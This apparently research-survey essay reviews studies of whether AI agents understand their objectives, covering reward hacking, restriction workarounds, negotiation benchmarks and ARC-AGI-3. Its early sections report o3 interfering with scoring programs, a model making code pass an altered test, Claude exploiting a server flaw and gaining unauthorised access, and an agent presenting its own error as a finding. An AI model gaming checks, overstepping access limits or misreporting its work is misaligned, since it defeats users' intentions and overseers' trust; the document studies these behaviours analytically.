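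In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes runs in which the model o3 got high scores by interfering with the scoring program or using answers the program had stored. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast piece of code but planned to return a stored answer. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did match the user's intention.

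The "yes" answers make the "no" answers more credible. If o3 had answered "no" only because the question implied that something was wrong, it would probably have done so every time. But METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan, so the answers show that o3 could recognise the mismatch but not whether it did so while planning. Its written reasoning provides some evidence about that. OpenAI shared 25 samples with METR, including the 15 that a classifier had rated most suspicious, and the flagged samples contained reasoning about how to exploit the scoring. But a model can reason about how to exploit the scoring without considering whether the user would object.

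METR also ran o3 on one task 20 times with the original instructions and 20 times with an added sentence asking it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% with the added request. The difference of three runs could be due to chance, but the request clearly didn't help. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR notes that the scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 may have realised this.

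People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, and METR knows of only one who did anything similar, so the instructions were probably clear enough. But o3's behaviour was also uncommon on most tasks. An earlier version did it in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of tasks called HCAST, but in every run of one task from another set, RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks let the model read the entire scoring function, which may have suggested the idea.

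### Work that people grade

When a person grades an agent's work, the agent has no automatic check to exploit. Epoch AI, a research group, graded models by hand on tasks its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

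Epoch had tested earlier versions a month before, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. This looks more like a false belief about what had gone wrong than an attempt to satisfy a grader. Asking GPT-6 Astra why the answers were missing would have helped to show which it was. If it had named the token budget, it would have known enough to avoid the mistake but not applied that knowledge.

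Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones, possibly because an open-ended task leaves the agent to work out part of the objective. Claude Fable 5.1 makes acceptable basic charts on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test. But when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a design, the model didn't work out from them what a good chart should leave out, and it produced a cluttered graph with too much information.

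### When a restriction blocks the task

Agents can also do what the user asked by means the user would have ruled out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judges the real-world impact to have been minimal.

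Agents often encounter restrictions as error messages, and working around errors is part of their job. If a folder has moved, the sales agent should look for the new location, but if the folder requires a password it doesn't have, it should ask. An agent that tries to get around the password may have mistaken the restriction for a fault, or it may have recognised the restriction and carried on.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. It tries to determine whether the models mistakenly believed that nobody would be harmed or disregarded the possible harm. They could have believed this because their instructions had described a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the real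 internet.

To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. So a false belief that the setting was simulated doesn't fully explain the behavior, at least for this model in this transcript. In the incidents, the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they attempted to stop, which doesn't suggest that they had goals of their own.

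### Misunderstanding, another goal or habit?

An agent that has misunderstood its objective should change its behavior when somebody states the objective more clearly, and it should defend what it did if asked. An agent that understands the objective but pursues something else might continue as before and admit the mismatch. GPT-5 fits the first description on the short programming problems, and o3 fits the second on METR's tasks. So whether an agent understands its objective depends on the model and the task, and for many individual runs the evidence is consistent with both explanations.

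In one such run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from relying on outdated names for two database settings, but an altered test required an outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote that the program should "still maintain backward compatibility" and made the code pass the test. Backward compatibility is a legitimate concern in software work, but here it defeated the purpose of the repair. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, which they used to look for cheating, accepted the explanation. It caught 57% to 65% of the improper passes on bug tasks. *EvilGenie* reports that a language model is highly effective at detecting reward hacking, but only in unambiguous cases.

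METR had the same difficulty. It left one task out of its count because models often used forbidden operations, and it couldn't tell whether they were exploiting a weak scorer or had forgotten the rule. In another task, agents often tried to read answers that weren't available. They wrongly assumed the answers were there, but they also seemed willing to use them.

A third explanation is that training has made cheating a habit. Developers reward models for high scores during training, but METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. Cheating in an evaluation is therefore a sign of what training has reinforced, much as a rat may go on pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. The added sentences made little difference to o3's behaviour, which looks habitual. But habit does not easily explain how o3 found different ways to defeat different scoring programs.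 Choosing methods for their effect on the score is goal-directed behaviour, and the goal is a high score.

A version of the devaluation test could help distinguish habit from goal. The experimenter would tell the agent that nobody will run the tests and that a programmer will use the code as written, then check that the agent has understood by asking it who will judge the work. An agent whose goal was to pass the tests would then have no reason to tailor its code to them. If it still did so, habit would be the better explanation.

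## Judging and making offers in negotiation

To do well, a negotiating agent has to work out what its partner wants and use that knowledge to get a better deal for the person it represents. In several recent experiments, models were much better at working out what the partner wanted than at using that knowledge.

### Bargaining over a car

Suppose a buyer and a seller have settled on a car but not on its price, which could be anywhere from $20,000 to $24,000, or on the delivery date, which could be anywhere from today to 40 days from now. The buyer needs the car soon. The seller mainly wants money but would also like some time. Each scores a possible deal out of 100:

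Buyer's utility = 40 × (24,000 − price)/4,000 + 60 × (40 − days)/40

Seller's utility = 60 × (price − 20,000)/4,000 + 40 × days/40

The 40 and 60 are utility weights, which measure how much each issue matters to each side. The obvious compromise is $22,000 and 20 days, which gives each side 50 points.

They can do better by trading a higher price for earlier delivery. Suppose the buyer offers to pay $400 more if the car comes four days sooner. The buyer loses 4 points on price but gains 6 on delivery, and the seller gains 6 on price but loses 4 on delivery, so each gains 2 points overall. Five such trades take them to $24,000 and delivery today, which gives each side 60 points.

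That deal is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. If the price were $400 lower, the buyer would gain 4 points and the seller would lose 6. The seller could recover those 6 points by delivering six days later, but the buyer would lose 9 points from the delay.

A Pareto-efficient deal can be very lopsided. For example, delivery today for $20,000 gives the buyer 100 points and the seller none. The seller should refuse this deal if another customer has made a better offer. The value of that other offer is the seller's reservation value, the fewest points a negotiator should accept. If each side could get 30 points elsewhere, both have a reservation value of 30.

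The Nash bargaining solution, a standard benchmark for a reasonable deal, accounts for these alternatives by maximizing the product of the two sides' gains over their reservation values. The compromise scores 20 × 20 = 400, and the deal at $24,000 scores 30 × 30 = 900, the highest possible score. If the buyer then finds an alternative worth 50 points, the solution changes to $23,500 and delivery today. The buyer pays less because walking away has become more attractive.

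Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two small Llama models on a bargaining problem. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the other gets the reverse. If each takes all of the good it values more, they score 400 points in total. If each takes the same share of A as of B, they always score 300. When the agents bargained freely and reached a deal, they averaged 301 points with one model and 304 with the other, so on average they gained almost none of the extra 100 points available. But their instructions only asked for a division that both would find acceptable, and an even split satisfies that.

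### Telling one side what the other wants

A negotiator who knows the partner's weights can see which trades to propose. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from this knowledge. The agents bargained over a car with ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. A program drew new weights for every negotiation but fixed the direction of some preferences, so that sellers always wanted a higher price. The researchers rescaled each agent's utility so that 0 was its reservation value and 1 its ideal deal.

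The four conditions varied which agents knew their partner's priorities: neither, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. An informed agent received a list sorting the partner's preferences into critical, important and flexible, along with advice on how to exploit it, such as never conceding something the partner values without getting something in return. The model Qwen3-235B played both sides in 100 negotiations per condition.

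| Who was informed | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. Chance is unlikely to explain the buyer's gain, but it could explain the seller's loss, which was less than two standard errors in both experiments. It is therefore safer to conclude that the information did not help the seller than that it hurt the seller.

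These averages seem to leave out negotiations that ended without a deal, which were most common when only the seller was informed. If each of those counts as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's stays at about 0.56, so by that measure the seller's knowledge helped neither side.

Sellers did badly in every condition because they made concessions without being paid for them. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. A seller who concedes on the interior should charge more for the car, but the average price differed by less than $1,000 between cases where the seller had conceded and cases where the buyer had.

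### What the agents believed and what they did

The informed sellers had noticed the list. Both models write out their reasoning before each offer, and Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract every claim in it about what the partner wanted. Each claim consists of a term and a direction, such as "price, lower", and counts as correct if the term is among the partner's five most heavily weighted and the direction is right. Informed agents reached an accuracy of roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, although sellers took longer to get there. Before any offer was made, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, and identified the trade-in and down payment as "areas I can push on".

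An informed agent can score well by repeating the list in its prompt, so a high score is weak evidence that it understands its partner. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, but it takes no insight to guess that a buyer wants a lower price. The researchers' argument requires only that the agents had the information in mind when they made their offers.

To see how they used it, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one and calculated two numbers:

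- **Concession** is how far the offer moved in the directions that the agent believed the partner wanted, added up over the terms it mentioned.
- **Own gain** is how far the offer moved in the agent's own favour, averaged over the terms that mattered most to it.

In the two-issue sale, suppose the seller moves the delivery date from 20 days to 12 because it believes the buyer is in a hurry. This change is a fifth of the delivery range, so the concession is 0.2. If the seller changes nothing else, its own gain, averaged over the two terms, is (0 − 0.2)/2 = −0.1. If it also raises the price from $22,000 to $23,600, which is two fifths of the price range, its own gain is (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = +0.1.

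When agents made a concession, their own gain that turn was usually close to zero or negative. Qwen sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers tended to withhold what they believed the seller wanted. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. DeepSeek sellers also conceded without getting anything in return, but DeepSeek buyers were more accommodating than Qwen buyers.

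Own gain can make good bargaining look bad, because it treats all of an agent's top priorities as equally important. If the seller in the example raises the price by only a fifth of its range, its own gain is zero, even though its utility rises by 4 points. Own gain also compares each offer with the agent's previous one, so a seller who opens at $24,000 and comes down slowly has a negative own gain at every step, even if the final price is excellent. The stronger evidence of bad bargaining is that sellers who gave up the model or interior they wanted did not end up with a higher price.

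The agents used what they knew to find deals that suited both sides better, but not to claim a larger share for themselves. When both sides had the list, their deals were closer to Pareto efficient, with the average distance from efficiency falling from 0.084 to 0.053 in a second set of negotiations.

### Making agents plan their trades

Cosentino and colleagues then tried making agents link their concessions to demands. Before every offer, both agents had to name a term to concede and a term to demand in return, and combine them in a sentence of the form "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___".

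The plans did not help. Among informed agents, the distance from an efficient deal was 0.058 with the plans and 0.053 without them. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered to set the down payment at 15% in exchange for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied that it could include the accessories but needed the trade-in value to go back to $5,000. Each proposal makes sense on its own, but the seller's dropped the $7,000 trade-in value, which was all the buyer had asked for.

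The researchers conclude that agents can state a trade but can't fit it into a strategy that runs over several turns. That may be right, but both sides had to use the template, so any advantages it gave them could have cancelled out. Giving it only to the seller would have tested whether planning helps a negotiator claim more.

### The pull of the first price

In negotiations that settled on a price for a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the first price either side proposed strongly predicted the final price. The weights on price were only weakly related to it, even though a seller with a high weight on price should give up other things to get more money.

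This looks like anchoring, a bias in which the first number someone hears influences a later judgment too much. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found a similar pattern when models bargained with copies of themselves over a single price. The correlation between the opening and final prices was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers' costs varied from 20 to 40, but their opening offers clustered on a few round figures, especially 50.

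A correlation between opening and final prices does not show that one caused the other, because both may depend on the same private limits. Following a high opening price can also be reasonable if it suggests that the seller has high costs, but this is harder to defend when sellers with very different costs all ask for 50.

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) tested the effect of a high opening price by having the seller ask for more at the start. In one negotiation over an apartment, raising the seller's opening price from $2,550 to $2,850 raised the agreed price from $2,150 to $2,400. GPT-4o buyers were nevertheless more satisfied with the higher opening price in 32 of 50 cases. They seem to have judged the deal by how far the seller had come down rather than by how close the price was to their own target. The reasoning model o1 was less affected by the high opening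 price and got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that buyers paid less on average when they named the first price.

Some models also ignore the quality of their alternatives, which should matter more than the opening price. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. The researchers varied the models' alternatives and time pressure. When o4-mini had background information about the house, its deals favored the weaker side, with a median price of $226,300 when the seller was in a strong position and $235,000 when the buyer was.

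### Asking for beliefs with every move

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its reasoning takes some interpretation. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had agents state their beliefs with each move. In their test, TERMS-Bench, an agent negotiates a single price with a program that has a hidden reservation price, a hidden level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model puts the program's moves into words but has no influence on them. Because the researchers know exactly how the program works, they can calculate what an agent should believe after every move and how well the best strategy would do.

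Thirteen models were tested in 1,800 negotiations each. All except GPT-4o-mini closed more than 90% of the possible deals, but they differed in how much of the available money they won. If a seller would accept $21,000 and a buyer would pay $23,000, there is $2,000 to divide, and a buyer who pays $21,600 gets 70% of it. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 69%, GPT-5.5 61% and GPT-4o-mini 19%. A script that always moved its offer 30% of the remaining distance toward its own limit got 39%.

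Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its partner but got only 60% of the available money. To find out why models fell short, the researchers gave them extra information in two forms. In one version, they supplied the probabilities a perfect reasoner would have assigned after each move. In the other, they revealed the partner's actual reservation price, urgency and stance.

Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its usual results and those of the best strategy. Giving it the actual facts closed the whole gap, and the model did even better than the researchers' calculated strategy, which used rounded values. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained after the researchers had told it everything.

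GPT-4o-mini's results resemble those of the informed sellers in the car study, because it had the knowledge but could not use it. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, bargained very well once it knew its partner's limit, but had trouble acting under uncertainty. The correct probabilities may have added little because its own estimates were already good enough, or because it could not turn probabilities into a good offer. A single price limit is also easier to exploit than priorities across ten terms, since the agent only has to offer slightly more than the partner's minimum.

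Extra information could still do harm. All 13 models got less money from versions of the program whose messages reflected its stance than from versions whose tone was uninformative. The difference was about 6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and less than 1 for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to agents conceding too much in response to friendly messages and negotiating worse under pressure.

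### Measuring agents against a theoretical optimum

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a buyer and a seller in a supply chain who bargain over how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay in total. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can against the other and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

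More capable models negotiated higher joint profits. The developers' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the greatest possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the three weakest models. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject them, while the flagship models never did. Reasoning may account for much of this difference, because two of the three weakest models don't reason before they answer. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does, and it achieved 98.7% of the possible profit.

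The flagship models lost this advantage once profits were discounted for delay. The agents' instructions included how quickly a deal would lose value with each round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. The equilibrium strategies needed 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98 and the flagship models 3.25. After discounting, the flagship models achieved 65.3% of the possible profit, the weakest models 65.4% and the equilibrium strategies 96.4%. The best models were good at finding a profitable contract but bad at agreeing on it quickly, even though their instructions plainly made speed part of the objective. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes only seconds.

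Capability also didn't reliably predict which side got the larger share of the profit. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the profit, slightly more than the 35.2% that the weaker GPT-5-mini got. But in negotiations between flagship models from different developers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. As in the car study, agents could find value for both sides more reliably than they could secure a large share of it for themselves.

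### Comparing offers or taking the first

An agent that can buy from several sellers can judge an offer more easily, by waiting for another one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents order from restaurants or hire contractors for customers. Each assistant must find the cheapest business that meets all of its customer's requirements. It can search, send messages, receive proposals and pay.

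Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The strongest models showed no such preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so they could consider several options that arrived together, but they failed to wait for more proposals before choosing.

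Taking the first proposal may not have left the customers worse off in this test. The three businesses in the test of search order were identical, and if the businesses here were too, all the proposals were equally good. But the assistants could not have known that without seeing the other proposals.

The habit probably did do harm in the wider market. When an assistant received only the three best matches for its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible results. An assistant can do well with that shortlist without comparing proposals, because every proposal is likely to be good. When the number of ordinary search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues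 suspect that early proposals were more likely to be poor in the longer lists, and that the assistants accepted them anyway.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports the same weakness in selling, where leading models focus too narrowly on the bids they already have and do not look into other buyers.

### Are the agents just being helpful?

Developers train models to be helpful, which may make them accommodating. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that something similar may lead negotiating agents to concede too early, but they did not test this. If they are right, a seller's agent that concedes too early is trying to help the buyer when it should be helping the seller. Better planning would not fix this, because the agent would be misreading its objective.

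The best evidence for this explanation comes from retraining. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose opening offers as a buyer were very close to its maximum budget. They rewarded it according to how much of the available money it saved. Within about 12 rounds of training, its opening offers were much lower. These led to deadlock for a while, and then the model learned to support them with persuasion. By the end, it got better prices than models more than ten times its size.

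Such a rapid change in opening offers suggests that the model could already make low offers but habitually made high ones. Its persuasion took longer to develop, so it probably also lacked some skill. The habit may not have come from training in helpfulness. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can itself bias a model towards closing deals. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy mainly to a model's initial training on text and its later training on example answers, and less to training on people's preferences.

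The same Qwen model accommodated its partners as a seller but held back as a buyer, so helpfulness alone does not explain its behavior. Perhaps the model associates selling with customer service. But the pattern varies between models and studies. DeepSeek buyers were accommodating too, and Ríos and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer.

The car study's instructions are another possible cause. They told both agents that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above their reservation value was better than none. The researchers had set that value at the worst contract the rules allowed, so nearly any deal qualified. An agent that gave way may have been doing what it was told. However, the sellers often gave things away without getting something back, which the instructions told them not to do.

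Asking the model for advice could help distinguish accommodation from inability. The experimenter would stop a negotiation, show the model playing the seller the offers so far and ask it, as an outside adviser, which of several replies would be best for the seller. If the model recommended a tough reply but made a soft one when negotiating, it would have the necessary judgment but not be using it. If it also recommended the soft reply, accommodation would be a less convincing explanation.

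### Do stronger models close the gap?

The larger comparisons of models show clear progress in some respects. Strong models rarely accept a deal that loses money, and they find most of the value that two sides can create together. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained about as well as possible when it knew its partner's limit. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they compared only four small models from one developer.

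Models have improved less steadily at claiming value. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 got more of the available money than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly less than Claude Opus 4.6. No model got more than about 77% of what the best strategy would have earned, and all of them did worse with partners whose messages revealed something useful. The car study is the most direct test of whether an agent can benefit from knowing its partner's priorities, but it covered only two models from 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated it with the leading models of 2026, so it is still unclear whether they would use the list to help the seller or the buyer.

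## Games with no stated goal: ARC-AGI-3

Unlike the negotiating agents, which all started with a list of goals, agents in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games get no rules or description of what counts as winning, so they have to work out both by playing. In March 2026, the best language models scored less than 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning from turn to turn.

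### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of 135 games. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which language models receive as text. On each turn the player presses a key, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and the game returns a new grid. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

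ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses a game called cd82, in which one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left of the screen. A new player sees only coloured cells and has to work out that some of them form a container, what each key does, and that the pattern is a target.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy and takes the place of instructions. Later levels are harder because they combine rules the player met earlier.

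When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the agent's one instruction, given in the prompt, was that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The benchmark therefore tests whether the agent can work out what counts as winning, not whether it will adopt a goal of its own, although the technical report mentions "intrinsic drive". The only confirmation the agent gets is that one level ends and the next begins.

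### Keeping out memorised solutions and lucky wins

The designers let the games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry, basic physics, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things. An agent can't assume that a key opens a door, as it could in Arghal and colleagues' mazes, because no game contains a recognisable key.

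Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To test this, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of the games. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. The Foundation had become suspicious of high scores on its previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles with worked examples. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green. That is the correct colour in ARC puzzles, but it was not given in the prompt.

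The designers also wanted to prevent agents from winning by luck. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that random search could beat some of the games in a 2025 preview. For the final version, the designers ran random players for up to a million steps and required that none of them beat any level after the first. They also mapped the situations that can arise in a level, estimated how often random play would win, and set a limit of one in 10,000. They were more lenient about first levels, and random play beats the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

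### Scoring a level

The score for a level compares the number of actions the agent took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 30 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (30/40)², or 56%. If it takes 60, it scores 25%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level. (The formula in the technical report would allow 132%, because it applies the limit before squaring, but the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%.)

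A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, and then gets stuck. Its score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21 = 33%

It could score at most 10/21, or 48%, however well it played those four levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

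An agent that finished every level but took three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%, so an agent can understand a fair amount and still score low. The Foundation squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions to separate nearly human play from wasteful play. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that this makes the score informative only when an agent is already close to human performance.

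### Who is the human baseline?

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could then set a standard that was nearly impossible to match, so the Foundation switched to the median player in April 2026. The technical report calls this player the "upper-median best human", which is confusing, but its examples show that the baseline is the middle player when everyone who completed the level is ranked by number of actions. If two players are in the middle, the baseline is the one who used more actions.

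The baseline for a level excludes people who never completed it. On the public games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The baseline for a hard final level therefore comes from a small group of the better players.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the human score as 100%. At least two people did finish every game, but an agent that scores 100% has done considerably better than the average person tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts that average at 48% on the public games, and momom2 estimates 40% to 80% from the published graphs.

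The comparison of actions may also favour the models somewhat. Human testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to finish quickly but weren't paid to save moves. It made sense for them to try something whenever that was faster than thinking about it, even if it used more moves.

### How models failed in the spring

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the private test games, 0.50%. To find out why models scored so low, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays from two models it tested soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

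The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout and wasted actions testing moves that make sense only in Breakout. A surface resemblance on the screen was enough to suggest a whole set of wrong rules.

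Some early wins were misleading. In ka59, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, so the model reached the goal without knowing the mechanics, as Allen's models did in the physics puzzles. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

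An agent with a wrong theory of the game may win one level, but it will find it hard to finish the whole game because later levels combine the rules. Every wasted action also lowers its score. A high score over many complete games is therefore much better evidence of understanding than one win.

### The rise to 100%

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. The early scores aren't strictly comparable with these because the Foundation reworded its prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, inviting models to carry notes forward. The Foundation did not retest six earlier models because of the cost, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

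In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarises long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning.

Other developers' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds scores for the Standard harness, where the order is different:

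| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models are still far behind at these games, even when they are good at puzzles that supply worked examples. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The ability to infer a rule from supplied examples is evidently not enough in games where the player has to produce the examples.

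### Astra's notes and programs

In the Standard harness, Astra developed a shorthand for each game. In one game with parts that extend and retract, it wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. In other notes, it matched each operation to the coordinates of the button that performs it. In another game, it recorded the turn number and its character's position, direction and carried items. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, and in July Opus 5 had written equations for reflections, but Astra's notes were more precise and packed in more information.

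These notes link actions to their effects and put several effects in order to reach a later state, which Opus 4.7 was missing in cd82. A world model serves this purpose, but a note shows only that Astra could write the rule down. With the Standard harness, an experimenter could easily check whether Astra relies on its notes by swapping two coordinates in a note between turns and seeing whether it presses the wrong button.

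In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. It built tools for each game, including programs that read the board and searched for a route. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with maze_solver.py, then added combat_solver.py for fighting and patrol_solver.py for guards that move. It used another program, sync_state.py, to compare its predictions with what happened.

The last program is especially relevant because Allen's models often wrongly predicted the results of their own successful actions. Astra checked such predictions as it played and could correct its model of the game when one was wrong. ARC Prize warns that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that human testers could not run code or take notes.

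Astra didn't need code to play efficiently. With its reasoning preserved and its effort at the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation found that once a leading model grasps the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The Foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to win.

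Such low counts leave little room for the trial and error that could solve a physics puzzle. But they don't show how well Astra chose its experiments, because these games have no measure of a good experiment like the one for a good question in Battleship. The Foundation estimates the fewest actions a player who already knows the rules would need, but nobody has calculated the best result for a player who has to discover them.

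### Does the harness supply understanding or memory?

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system and not to Astra alone. It points to Astra's scores at different effort settings:

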